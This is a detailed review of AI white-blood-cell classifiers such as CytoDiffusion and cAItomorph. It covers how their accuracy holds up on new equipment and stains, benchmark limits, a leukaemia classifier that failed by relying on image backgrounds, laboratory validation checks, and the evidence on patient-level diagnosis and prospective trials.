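Deltadahl and colleagues trained each model on Raabin-WBC's training set and tested it on two other sets. Test-B is a part of Raabin-WBC with the same stain, but its images were taken with a different microscope and phone camera. LISC differs in stain as well. Its images have a lower resolution, so the team shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and standard deviation across five runs of training and testing.

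| Model | Test-B | LISC |
|---|---|---|
| CytoDiffusion | 98.39% ± 0.34 | 85.85% ± 2.66 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 96.91% ± 2.24 | 74.38% ± 4.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.75% ± 2.94 | 62.28% ± 14.47 |
| Method of Tsutsui and colleagues | 92.98% ± 1.84 | 70.84% ± 6.10 |

The Test-B results don't show which of the top three models is best. Test-B has 1,971 neutrophils, 148 lymphocytes and no other cell types, and Tsutsui and colleagues consider it unsuitable for this kind of comparison. Each misclassified lymphocyte lowers balanced accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so CytoDiffusion's lead of 1.48 points is equivalent to classifying four or five more lymphocytes correctly. EfficientNetV2-M's score varied by more than 1.48 points between runs.

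Test-B is more useful for checking whether a model recognises Raabin-WBC's separately photographed basophils by the look of the image. The Iranian team used only two phones and two microscopes. They photographed the basophils with one phone and microscope and the rest of the training cells with the other pair, according to *New segmentation and feature extraction algorithm for classification of white blood cells*. The Test-B images therefore almost certainly come from the same equipment as the basophils, and a model using this shortcut would label many of Test-B's neutrophils as basophils.

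Something like this may have happened to the networks that Mousavi Kouzehkanan and colleagues trained. Their ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the neutrophils in Test-B. They do not report how many cells it assigned to each type, but their figures imply that it labelled about 1,400 of the 2,119 cells as monocytes, eosinophils or basophils, none of which are in the set. CytoDiffusion and its two main rivals all scored above 96%, so none of them can have relied heavily on this shortcut. Random colour changes during training probably helped all three.

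LISC gives stronger evidence because it contains all five types in similar numbers. But it has only 257 images, so CytoDiffusion's lead of 11.47 points amounts to about 29 images. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the lead, since the 95% interval for the average lead over five runs is roughly 5 to 18 points. However, all five runs used the same 257 images, and another sample of that size could shift either model's score by four or five points.

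CytoDiffusion's equal priors also help it on LISC, because basophils make up 21% of LISC but only 2% of Raabin-WBC's training images. Tsutsui and colleagues' repaired ResNet-50 correctly classified all 56 neutrophils in LISC but only 17 of the 55 basophils, and often classified the others as eosinophils or monocytes. Correctly classifying 88% of the basophils instead of 31% would by itself add 11 percentage points to the ResNet-50's balanced accuracy.

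CytoDiffusion's entire lead could therefore come from basophils. The preprint gives no LISC results by cell type, so readers cannot check this. Rescaling the other networks' outputs to equal priors would show how much of the lead remains.

### Why a generative classifier may hold up better

CytoDiffusion's result on LISC is striking because it was the least accurate of the three models on Raabin-WBC's main test set. Researchers call it effective robustness when a model does better on changed images than its accuracy on images from the original source would predict. The generative classifier that Li, Kumar and Pathak tested on tissue slides is a less clear case because it was ahead at the original hospitals, by 98.3% to 95.2%, as well as at a new one.

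Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to differences in training. Suppose a background tint happens to identify basophils. A discriminative network can use the tint to classify them correctly and confidently. Its error is then close to zero, so further training hardly changes its weights, and it may never learn to recognise the granules. A diffusion model's errors stay large until it has learned the granules too, because the tint does not help it locate them.

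This may be why CytoDiffusion did well, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. CytoDiffusion also had far richer pretraining, and it averages its errors over many randomly recoloured copies of each cell. The preprint does not make clear whether the rival networks also classified recoloured copies. Averaging their predictions over such copies would be an easy way to test whether this matters.

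The central mask probably did not exclude any background from the scores, unless the team used a smaller circle than usual. A 224 by 224 pixel image has a latent grid only 28 positions wide, so a circle with the usual radius of 20 positions would cover all of it.

### Blasts, patients and newer rivals

Raabin-WBC's training set and LISC contain only the five main types of white cell, so the tests do not show whether CytoDiffusion can recognise a blast under a new stain, or whether its anomaly score would still flag one. The two datasets also contain no artefacts, which may vary even more between laboratories than cells do.

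Patients also differ between hospitals. Nearly all the Raabin-WBC films were normal, and the normal ones came from people aged 12 to 70. A children's hospital or a cancer centre would see cells that look different for biological reasons, even with identical equipment.

The comparison also lacks a foundation model trained on blood cells. Muminov and Pham's CytoDINO would be a good one to test on LISC, because it has already worked on Raabin-WBC's main test set despite new equipment, a different stain and a change from bone marrow to blood.

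### Artificial damage in WBCBench 2026

WBCBench 2026, a competition with 13 cell types and 101 valid entries, partly tested robustness. Tian and colleagues imitated changes in equipment by blurring and cropping images, adding noise, and shifting colour or brightness. They left 35% of the test images unchanged and degraded 45% mildly, 15% moderately and 5% extremely.

Competitors could train their models on the same kinds of damage they would face in the test, which affected about 70% of the labelled training images and 65% of the test images. All the blood films came from one institution, with a standard stain and a fixed imaging system. The competition therefore shows how well models handle poor images of a familiar kind, which is easier than handling images from a new laboratory.

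Blasts were still difficult to classify, with the ten best entries averaging an F1 of 0.871. At that score, a model with equal sensitivity and precision would miss about 116 of the 902 blasts in the test set and mistake about as many other cells for blasts. Tian and colleagues do not report scores by level of damage, so it is unclear how many of these errors were due to the damage.

The entries give only indirect evidence about which remedies work. *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* adjusted every image's colours towards a common standard and came sixth, with a macro-F1 of 0.708. Since all the films had the same stain, this step could correct little more than the artificial colour changes.

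*A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification* (Dai, Ng and Chen, 2026) describes a system that came tenth with a score of 0.682. The system first assigns a cell to a broad family and then chooses a type within it. Without this step, the combined models scored 0.625, slightly below the organisers' plain ResNet-50 at 0.635. Much of the gain therefore came from distinguishing similar cell types better, which would help even on perfect images.

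### Foundation models on other collections

In August 2026, Sharma and Tapadiva tested how 15 networks handled real changes of source. All 15 had scored at least 0.98 in macro-F1 on the Barcelona collection (PBC). Their scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.70 on three other collections, without further training. The table shows five of the networks.

| Network | PBC | Munich, 18,365 images | Munich Leukemia Laboratory | Raabin-WBC |
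|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom, large | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom, small | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| RedDino (for red cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| ViT-B (everyday photographs) | 0.993 | 0.616 | 0.571 | 0.439 |
| CLIP-B/16 (captioned web images) | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

The best network on PBC, the large version of DinoBloom, came tenth on the Munich Leukemia Laboratory's images, even though its developers had included those images in its training. A laboratory that chose a network by its score on PBC could easily choose the wrong one. The medium version of DinoBloom labelled 57% of the Munich lymphocytes as neutrophils and identified only 16% correctly.

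The classifiers also stayed confident as their accuracy fell. The average gap between the two was 0.4 percentage points on PBC and about 35 points on the other collections. Artificial changes to the stain did not reproduce the failure. They hardly affected DinoBloom, but it did badly on the real images. This is another reason to treat WBCBench as a limited test.

These results probably overstate how badly a fully retrained model would do, because Sharma and Tapadiva left the networks' weights unchanged. They did not test CytoDiffusion, but the three collections would be a harder test for it than LISC, with thousands of images instead of 257.

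### A near-perfect leukaemia classifier that failed

Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification*, tried to distinguish acute lymphoblastic from acute myeloid leukaemia using images of single cells. They first split the images at random, training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. With each of three networks, the classifiers recognised at least 99.7% of the lymphoblastic cells.

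They then trained three classifiers on two collections and tested them on two others. Two recognised none of the 130 lymphoblastic cells, and the third recognised three. The first two labelled every cell as myeloid, but still had an overall accuracy of 96.2% because the other 3,294 cells in the test set were myeloid.

The training data explain the collapse. All the lymphoblastic training cells came from one collection and all the myeloid cells from another. The researchers had replaced the black backgrounds of the lymphoblastic images with background from a healthy person's film. A classifier could therefore separate the two diseases perfectly by the background alone. When the researchers retrained part of each network, the training error fell to zero by the second pass through the images, leaving no error to make the network learn features of the cells. A generative classifier might well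 have failed too, because the background matched the disease in every training image.

The simpler task of separating leukaemic from normal cells went better. The training images for each group came from several collections, and the best system scored 94.2% on an unseen collection of 260 images. All the leukaemic cells in that test were lymphoblastic, so the result does not show how well the system would recognise myeloid leukaemia.

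The Czech collection by Bodzas and colleagues contains both lymphoid and myeloid blasts, imaged with a single microscope, although Zamora and colleagues say they know of no public collection with both kinds of leukaemia. Testing on the Czech collection would show whether a classifier can tell the two apart without clues from the image background.

### Checks before and during use

A laboratory cannot assume that the published accuracy will hold for its own films. It should first have its own experts label a sample of cells from its own equipment, without seeing the software's answers. If the software recognises 90 of 100 cells of one type, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Basophils make up about 1% of white cells, so finding 100 in ordinary films would require examining about 10,000 white cells. Choosing films that are rich in the rarer types is more practical.

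The sample should also cover many patients, both with and without leukaemia. One patient's blasts tend to look alike, so 100 blasts from 20 people are much more informative than 100 from one person. The films should come from different days because stains vary from batch to batch.

The next step is to compare the experts' labels with the software's for each cell type. The software can be 96% accurate overall and still fail completely on one type, as the leukaemia study shows. The comparison should also show which wrong labels the software gives. A blast labelled as a monocyte may still prompt a closer look if the monocyte count is unusually high, but one labelled as a neutrophil will probably go unnoticed among thousands of neutrophils.

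The laboratory then needs new thresholds for referring uncertain cells and flagging unfamiliar ones. Suppose the threshold for unfamiliar cells flags 4% of normal cells where the model was developed and 30% under a new stain. On a film with 200 normal white cells, false alarms would rise from 8 to 60. The laboratory can set each threshold on half of its labelled sample and check it on the other half.

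Correcting the confidence scores may take few labelled cells. Sharma and Tapadiva divided each network's raw class scores by a single number, which they chose using labelled cells from the new source. With 32 cells, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 35 percentage points to 9. This correction does not change any of the labels the classifier assigns. A single number also cannot correct a model that is overconfident only about blasts, so the laboratory would still need to check the confidence scores for each cell type.

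If the results are poor, the laboratory can retrain the model on some of its own labelled cells and test it on cells from other patients. Training on one new source may also improve results on others. When Sharma and Tapadiva retrained a general network on one Munich collection, its macro-F1 rose by 0.32 on that collection, 0.19 on the other Munich collection and 0.33 on Raabin-WBC.

Once the software is in use, the laboratory should track its average confidence, the share of cells it refers and the proportion of each cell type. A sudden change after a new batch of stain would be a reason to investigate. A busy week in the leukaemia clinic could cause a similar change, so staff would need to compare films from similar patients. Photographing the same few slides every week would help distinguish a problem with the microscope or camera from a change in patients or stain.

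Staff should also check a random sample of the labels that the software accepted, in case its accuracy falls while its confidence stays high. Suppose they check 200 a month and investigate if they find ten or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 2%, they will have a false alarm in fewer than one month in a hundred. They will almost certainly notice a rise to 10%, but in any one month they have only about a 28% chance of noticing a rise to 4%. Detecting small changes quickly would take a much larger sample, and even then rare types such as blasts would need a separate check.

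## From flagged cells to a patient's diagnosis

A blast in the blood can indicate leukaemia, but doctors do not diagnose the disease from a single cell, and a blood film alone is often not enough for a diagnosis. CytoDiffusion's published results all concern single cells. Its value to a patient would depend on how many cells it flags across a whole film and on what doctors do next.

### From the blood counter to the marrow

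Laboratories make many of their blood films because an automatic counter has flagged the sample. Software that classifies cells on films cannot help a patient if the laboratory never makes a film from their sample. *Diagnostic accuracy of automated hematology analyzer abnormal flags for detecting hematological malignancies*, a 2026 review, includes studies in which the share of abnormal samples flagged ranged from 46% for one counter to 100% for others.

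In *Advantages of AI-based whole blood film scanning for blast detection*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 157 samples with very low white cell counts at a Beijing hospital. Experts found blasts in 17. The hospital's counter had flagged 8 of those 17 and 37 samples without blasts. Not all 17 patients were in haematology or cancer wards, and some had come in with a fever, a cough or mouth ulcers.

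If a haematologist confirms blasts on the film, the patient normally needs a marrow examination, in which a doctor draws a little bone marrow through a needle. At the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, staff first study the cells' appearance and use flow cytometry, and the results guide which chromosome and gene tests they run, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Better Leukemia Diagnostics Through AI (BELUGA)*.

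Flow cytometry can also check a blast count in the blood. In *The Application Value of Flow Cytometry-Based Peripheral Blood Leukocyte Classification*, flow cytometry detected blasts in all 78 samples where microscopists had found them, and in 2 of the 14 where they had not. Those two count as false positives because microscopy was the reference, but flow cytometry may have detected blasts that the microscopists missed.

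The final diagnosis depends partly on the percentage of cells that are blasts. *Putting the I in AML* (De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), explains that one of the two current classifications uses thresholds of 10% and 20% blasts to separate myelodysplastic syndromes, an intermediate category and AML. The other drops the 20% threshold for leukaemias defined by certain genetic changes, so a genetic test can establish a diagnosis that a cell count could not. Where a threshold still applies, sampling error matters. If 20% of a patient's cells are blasts, a count of 200 cells will usually give a figure between 14% and 26%.

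Speed matters most in acute promyelocytic leukaemia, where De Marchi and colleagues warn that any delay carries an immediate risk of death. The abnormal cells in this disease are mainly promyelocytes, which CytoData groups with later immature granulocytes. Those later cells can appear in the blood during an ordinary infection. A version of CytoDiffusion trained on those classes could therefore report many immature granulocytes without showing that the patient might have this leukaemia.

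### Counting flags on a film of 200 cells

In the experiment that withheld blasts from training, CytoDiffusion had a sensitivity of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.962. The table applies those rates to films of 200 white cells and assumes that errors on different cells are independent. The last column shows how often a film would have at least 15 flagged cells.

| Blasts among 200 cells | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Films with 15 or more flags |
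|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 19% | 4% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 56% | 73% |
| 40 | 36.2 | 6.1 | 86% | nearly 100% |

If a single flag triggered an alarm, more than 999 in 1,000 films without blasts would cause a false alarm. Software working alone therefore needs a minimum number of flags per film before it raises an alarm. A threshold of 15 flags keeps false alarms to about 1% of blast-free films and catches every film with 40 blasts, but it misses nearly all films with 2. A threshold of 10 would catch about 45% of films with 2 blasts, but it would also raise false alarms on 23% of blast-free films.

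The calculation looks much better if a person checks every flagged cell, as the team intends. On a film with 2 blasts, CytoDiffusion would flag at least one 99% of the time, and the reader would look at about nine images instead of 200. A laboratory with 100 mostly normal films a day would have around 760 flagged cells to check, many of them probably harmless oddities.

This plan relies on the reader to recognise a blast among eight or so look-alikes, and observers often disagree about which cells are blasts. The reader also needs more than a cropped picture. Xu and colleagues note that their fifteen morphologists used the rest of the film to judge unusual cells, whereas the commercial analyser relied on isolated features. A large, pale lymphocyte is less worrying if the patient has a viral infection and the film is full of similar cells. The reader should therefore be able to jump from a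 flagged cell to its place on the slide.

### Errors that affect a whole slide

The table unrealistically assumes that errors are independent. If a technician stains a film too darkly, the software may wrongly flag many of its normal cells. Suppose the false-flag rate is 1.8% on half of all films and 5.8% on the other half. The average is still 3.8%, but about 9% of blast-free films, instead of 1%, would have 15 or more flags. Nearly all of those false alarms would come from the badly stained half.

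Missed blasts can also be concentrated in a few patients. If the roughly 10% of blasts that CytoDiffusion missed came almost entirely from one patient in ten, those patients' films could look normal no matter how many cells the software examined.

Bias in one direction does not average out either, even though counting more cells makes the percentage more precise. Xu and colleagues found that the analyser tended to assign ambiguous cells to an earlier stage of development, while people favoured a later one. A program that calls some promyelocytes blasts will report too many blasts on every film that contains promyelocytes.

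### What examining more cells achieves

If 1% of the white cells are blasts, a random sample of 200 includes at least one 87% of the time. CytoDiffusion misses some blasts, so the chance that it flags at least one is 84%. With 500 cells, that chance rises to 99%, but a person would have to check about 23 flagged cells, and one processor would need 15 minutes to analyse the film.

Software working alone would need far more cells. Among 5,000 cells from a blast-free film, it would flag about 190, give or take 14. If 1% of the cells were blasts, it would flag about 233. A threshold of 222 flags would keep false alarms near 1% and catch about 80% of films with 1% blasts, compared with 4% when counting 200 cells. Counting more cells reduces the effect of chance, but a small change in stain can then look like a real finding. If the change raised the false-flag rate from 3.8% to 4.7%, a blast-free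 film would have 235 flags, about as many as a film with 1% blasts.

These sums also assume that blasts are spread evenly over the film, but Wang and colleagues found 68% of the blasts they detected in clusters towards the thick end. Only 32% lay in the region that analysers normally scan, where the thick part of the film thins out.

This helps explain why standard counts did badly in their study. When aiming for 200 cells, a Chinese analyser called Cygnus found blasts in 9 of the 17 affected patients, and a CellaVision machine found them in 8. Together they found blasts in 11 patients. When Cygnus scanned the whole slide, it found blasts in all 17. This took about 10 minutes per film, compared with 40 for a person. Some of the difference arose because the machines could not find 200 white cells in the usual region of many of these samples.

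The result favours whole-slide scanning, though some of the researchers work for the company that makes Cygnus. Finding blasts in all 17 patients is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 80%. All the machines wrongly labelled some other cells as blasts, and experts reviewed their output. CytoDiffusion only classifies cell images that other equipment has already cropped, so it cannot detect a blast that the scanner never photographed.

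### A model tested on patients

*AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears* (Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative patient-level study of blood film AI. Its model, cAItomorph, first appeared in a 2025 preprint and assigns each patient to one of eight groups: healthy, six kinds of blood cancer or related disease, and "reactive changes", which are abnormalities caused by something else, such as an infection.

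The researchers collected more than 3.2 million cell images from 6,115 patients and 495 healthy stem cell donors, all processed in Munich in 2021 and 2022. They excluded patients who had already had chemotherapy and set aside those with double or unclear diagnoses. This left 1,634 people for training and 409 for testing.

cAItomorph uses DinoBloom, the blood cell foundation model, to turn each cell image into 768 numbers. A second network combines up to 500 cells into one description of the patient, and a classifier turns that into a probability for each group. Nobody labelled the individual cells. The model learned from each patient's final diagnosis, which rested on marrow examination, flow cytometry and genetic tests. This avoids the main weakness of CytoData, where the reference for each cell is an expert's opinion of a picture.

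The model chose the right group for 72% of test patients. It did badly on diseases that leave few traces in the blood, recognising only 40% of lymphomas. It also misclassified 9 of 37 patients with AML as having myelodysplastic syndromes. All the misclassified AML patients had fewer than 20% myeloblasts (blasts of the myeloid line) in their blood. Even a perfect classifier of single cells would face the same limit, because a blood sample doesn't include the cells that remain in the marrow.

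### What the lower false discovery rate means

The cAItomorph model can also help decide who needs a marrow examination. The researchers added up its probabilities for the six disease groups and recommended the procedure when the total was above 0.5. Of these recommendations, 8.7% were for people without a blood cancer (the false discovery rate). In the patients' actual care, 13.5% of those who had a marrow examination turned out to have only reactive changes. The model recommended the procedure for all 46 patients with acute leukaemia.

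Dasdelen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.83 at this threshold. Applied to the 409 test patients, those rates give approximately these numbers:

| | Marrow examination recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 268 with a blood cancer or related disease | 252 | 16 |
| 42 with reactive changes and 99 healthy donors | 24 | 117 |

Of the model's 276 recommendations, 24 were false alarms, which gives the 8.7%. The earlier figure of 13.5% is the share of patients who had the procedure and had reactive changes (42 of 310). The model recognised 98% of the healthy donors, so nearly all its false alarms must have been patients with reactive changes. It would therefore have spared about 18 to 20 of those 42 patients an unnecessary marrow examination, but it would also have failed to recommend one for 16 people who had a blood cancer or related disease.

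That is a poor trade-off if doctors rely on the model alone, but symptoms and other blood tests can also point to disease, and none of the 16 had acute leukaemia. A lower threshold would miss fewer patients but spare fewer people the needle. The result for acute leukaemia is also uncertain, since no misses among 46 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

Earlier accounts of the model give different numbers. The preprint, *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort*, reports a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.88. These would imply a false discovery rate of about 6%, but the preprint also reports a rate of 8.7%. The published figures are consistent with each other. In CORDIS's *AI-based leukemia detection in routine diagnostic blood smear data*, which covers the project up to May 2025, the reduction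 was only from 13.8% to 12%.

The preprint suggests using the model for screening in general practice, where the results would probably be much worse. About two thirds of the test patients had a blood cancer or related disease. If only 1% of a group of 10,000 people had one, then at the published rates the model would find 94 of the 100 patients and raise 1,683 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Specificity might also be lower in general practice, because stem cell donors are usually young and fit, while many people who visit a doctor have a chronic illness or infection that can change how their blood cells look.

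Results for leukaemia were encouraging in two other collections. The model recognised 94% of 129 patients with AML in one and 76% of 106 patients with acute leukaemia in the other, which had a noticeably different stain. It classed every patient in the second collection as having a malignancy, but that collection contains no healthy people, so a model that classed every sample with an unfamiliar stain as malignant would have scored just as well.

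### Results for cells and results for patients

A system can do well on each part of a task and still be less accurate in diagnosing the patient. *An AI-powered self-driving microscope for low-cost acute leukemia detection* (2026) describes ALLocate, an attachment that lets an ordinary microscope examine marrow slides automatically. ALLocate distinguished useful regions of a slide from others with an AUC above 0.99, but its diagnosis for the whole slide was right 88% of the time. The study used 165 physical slides from several institutions.

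Confidence cut-offs can also be less useful for diagnosing patients than for classifying cells. *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* (2026) tested a program that predicts the type of leukaemia from routine laboratory values, using records of 6,206 patients at 20 centres. With a strict cut-off, the program reached an AUC of 0.94 for AML but made no prediction for between 71% and 93% of patients. A program that gives no answer for most patients may save very little time, whereas a cell classifier can still save time when it passes a fifth of its cells to a person.

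The researchers then replaced the cut-off with two methods for detecting unusual patients. This excluded only 12.1% of patients, and among those who had fallen below the old cut-off, the AUC for AML rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Combining CytoDiffusion's separate scores for doubtful and unfamiliar cells might similarly be more useful than using either alone, but nobody has tested this on patients.

### Prospective studies

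All the cAItomorph results come from stored images of patients whose diagnoses the laboratory already knew. A prospective study applies a model to new patients before anyone knows their diagnoses, so researchers cannot choose convenient cases or adjust the model to fit them. Dasdelen and colleagues call for such a study at several centres.

The Munich Leukemia Laboratory registered a study called BELUGA years ago. The plan was to train a neural network on 25,000 digitised films and 25,000 sets of flow cytometry data, then compare its diagnoses with the laboratory's own on samples from new patients. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the main measures are the sensitivity and specificity of the diagnosis, the most probable diagnosis and the time taken to reach it. The plan also includes examining whether the AI's answers would change which tests follow.

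BELUGA started in January 2020, and its planned completion date was July 2025. The registry still listed it as recruiting at the last update, in December 2024, according to DataLookout's page of the same name. The laboratory plans to keep training the algorithm on newly collected data, according to its own account, Haferlach's *BELUGA*. That could improve the algorithm, but the version tested on the last patients would differ from the one tested on the first. The results will be easier to interpret if the researchers report them separately for each version.

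Another study, by Harvard Medical School and two hospitals in Taiwan, tested whether AI makes doctors better at their work, which is closer to CytoDiffusion's purpose. It compared how well clinicians detected acute promyelocytic leukaemia with and without help from an AI system called LEAP. DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, gives the study's status as completed.

De Marchi and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to mid-April 2026 and found no prospective evaluation of an AI tool for AML as a real-time decision aid. They identified 21 tools that had been tested at an outside institution or cleared by a regulator. Three were FDA-cleared systems for examining cell images, which had reached the market without a prospective trial of their usefulness in AML.

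### CytoDiffusion's own status

A year after publication, CytoDiffusion appears to have no registered trial and no independent replication of its results. De Marchi and colleagues list it as a research tool without regulatory clearance and place it in the third of their five levels of readiness, which requires testing at other institutions. The tests on images from other equipment may justify that level for cell classification, but they do not externally validate a test for AML, because the images contained no blasts and no patient received a diagnosis in those tests.

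Their review also repeats the claims that the team trained CytoDiffusion on more than 500,000 images and that the system classifies cells more accurately than haematologists. The preprint supports neither claim. Readers who see these claims in a medical journal may reasonably assume that someone has checked them.

The researchers see the system as support for trained clinicians, not a replacement, and told the University of Cambridge that they still need to test it on diverse groups of patients. Parashkev Nachev, a senior author, argues that the real value of medical AI in general lies in giving doctors greater diagnostic power than experts can achieve, not in imitating experts at lower cost. A study that measures only agreement with experts could not show this. Researchers would need to follow patients to a diagnosis based on marrow and genetic tests, and check whether the software had flagged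 films that experts had passed as normal.

The same study could measure the effect on haematologists' decisions. Some would read films with CytoDiffusion's flags and some without, and researchers would compare how many leukaemias each group found, how long they took, and how many people had unnecessary marrow examinations. The study would have to be large, because showing that the system misses fewer than 1% of patients with blasts would require about 300 such patients with no misses. In the three-month Beijing study, 17 of 157 patients with low white cell counts had blasts. At that rate, one hospital would need more than four years to find 300.

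Testing for fairness would require even more patients. De Marchi and colleagues want developers to report accuracy and calibration by age and sex, and where possible by ethnicity and genetic ancestry. They point out that most AI models for AML come from academic centres in the United States and Western Europe, and that children are badly underrepresented. The CytoDiffusion preprint has no results for individual patients, so we can't tell from it whether the system works equally well for all groups. With 50 leukaemia patients in each of two groups and a sensitivity near 90%, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 12 percentage points, so a fairly serious gap could go unnoticed.

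The team may be able to collect more varied data through the BloodCounts! consortium, which, according to Cambridge CARES, has partners in Gambia, Ghana and India as well as in Europe. The Singapore project, which Michael Roberts helps to lead, also aims to prepare for regulatory approval in Singapore and the UK. But the project will first apply its model to stroke and lung cancer. Approval of that model, which relies mainly on blood counts, would not cover CytoDiffusion.

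CytoDiffusion's developers would also need to define clearly what it does without supervision. If it only suggested labels, they could propose the same arrangement as for the DC-1, in which an operator verifies every cell. But they plan to let it handle routine cells automatically, and a regulator would probably want evidence about the errors it would make on cells that nobody reviews.
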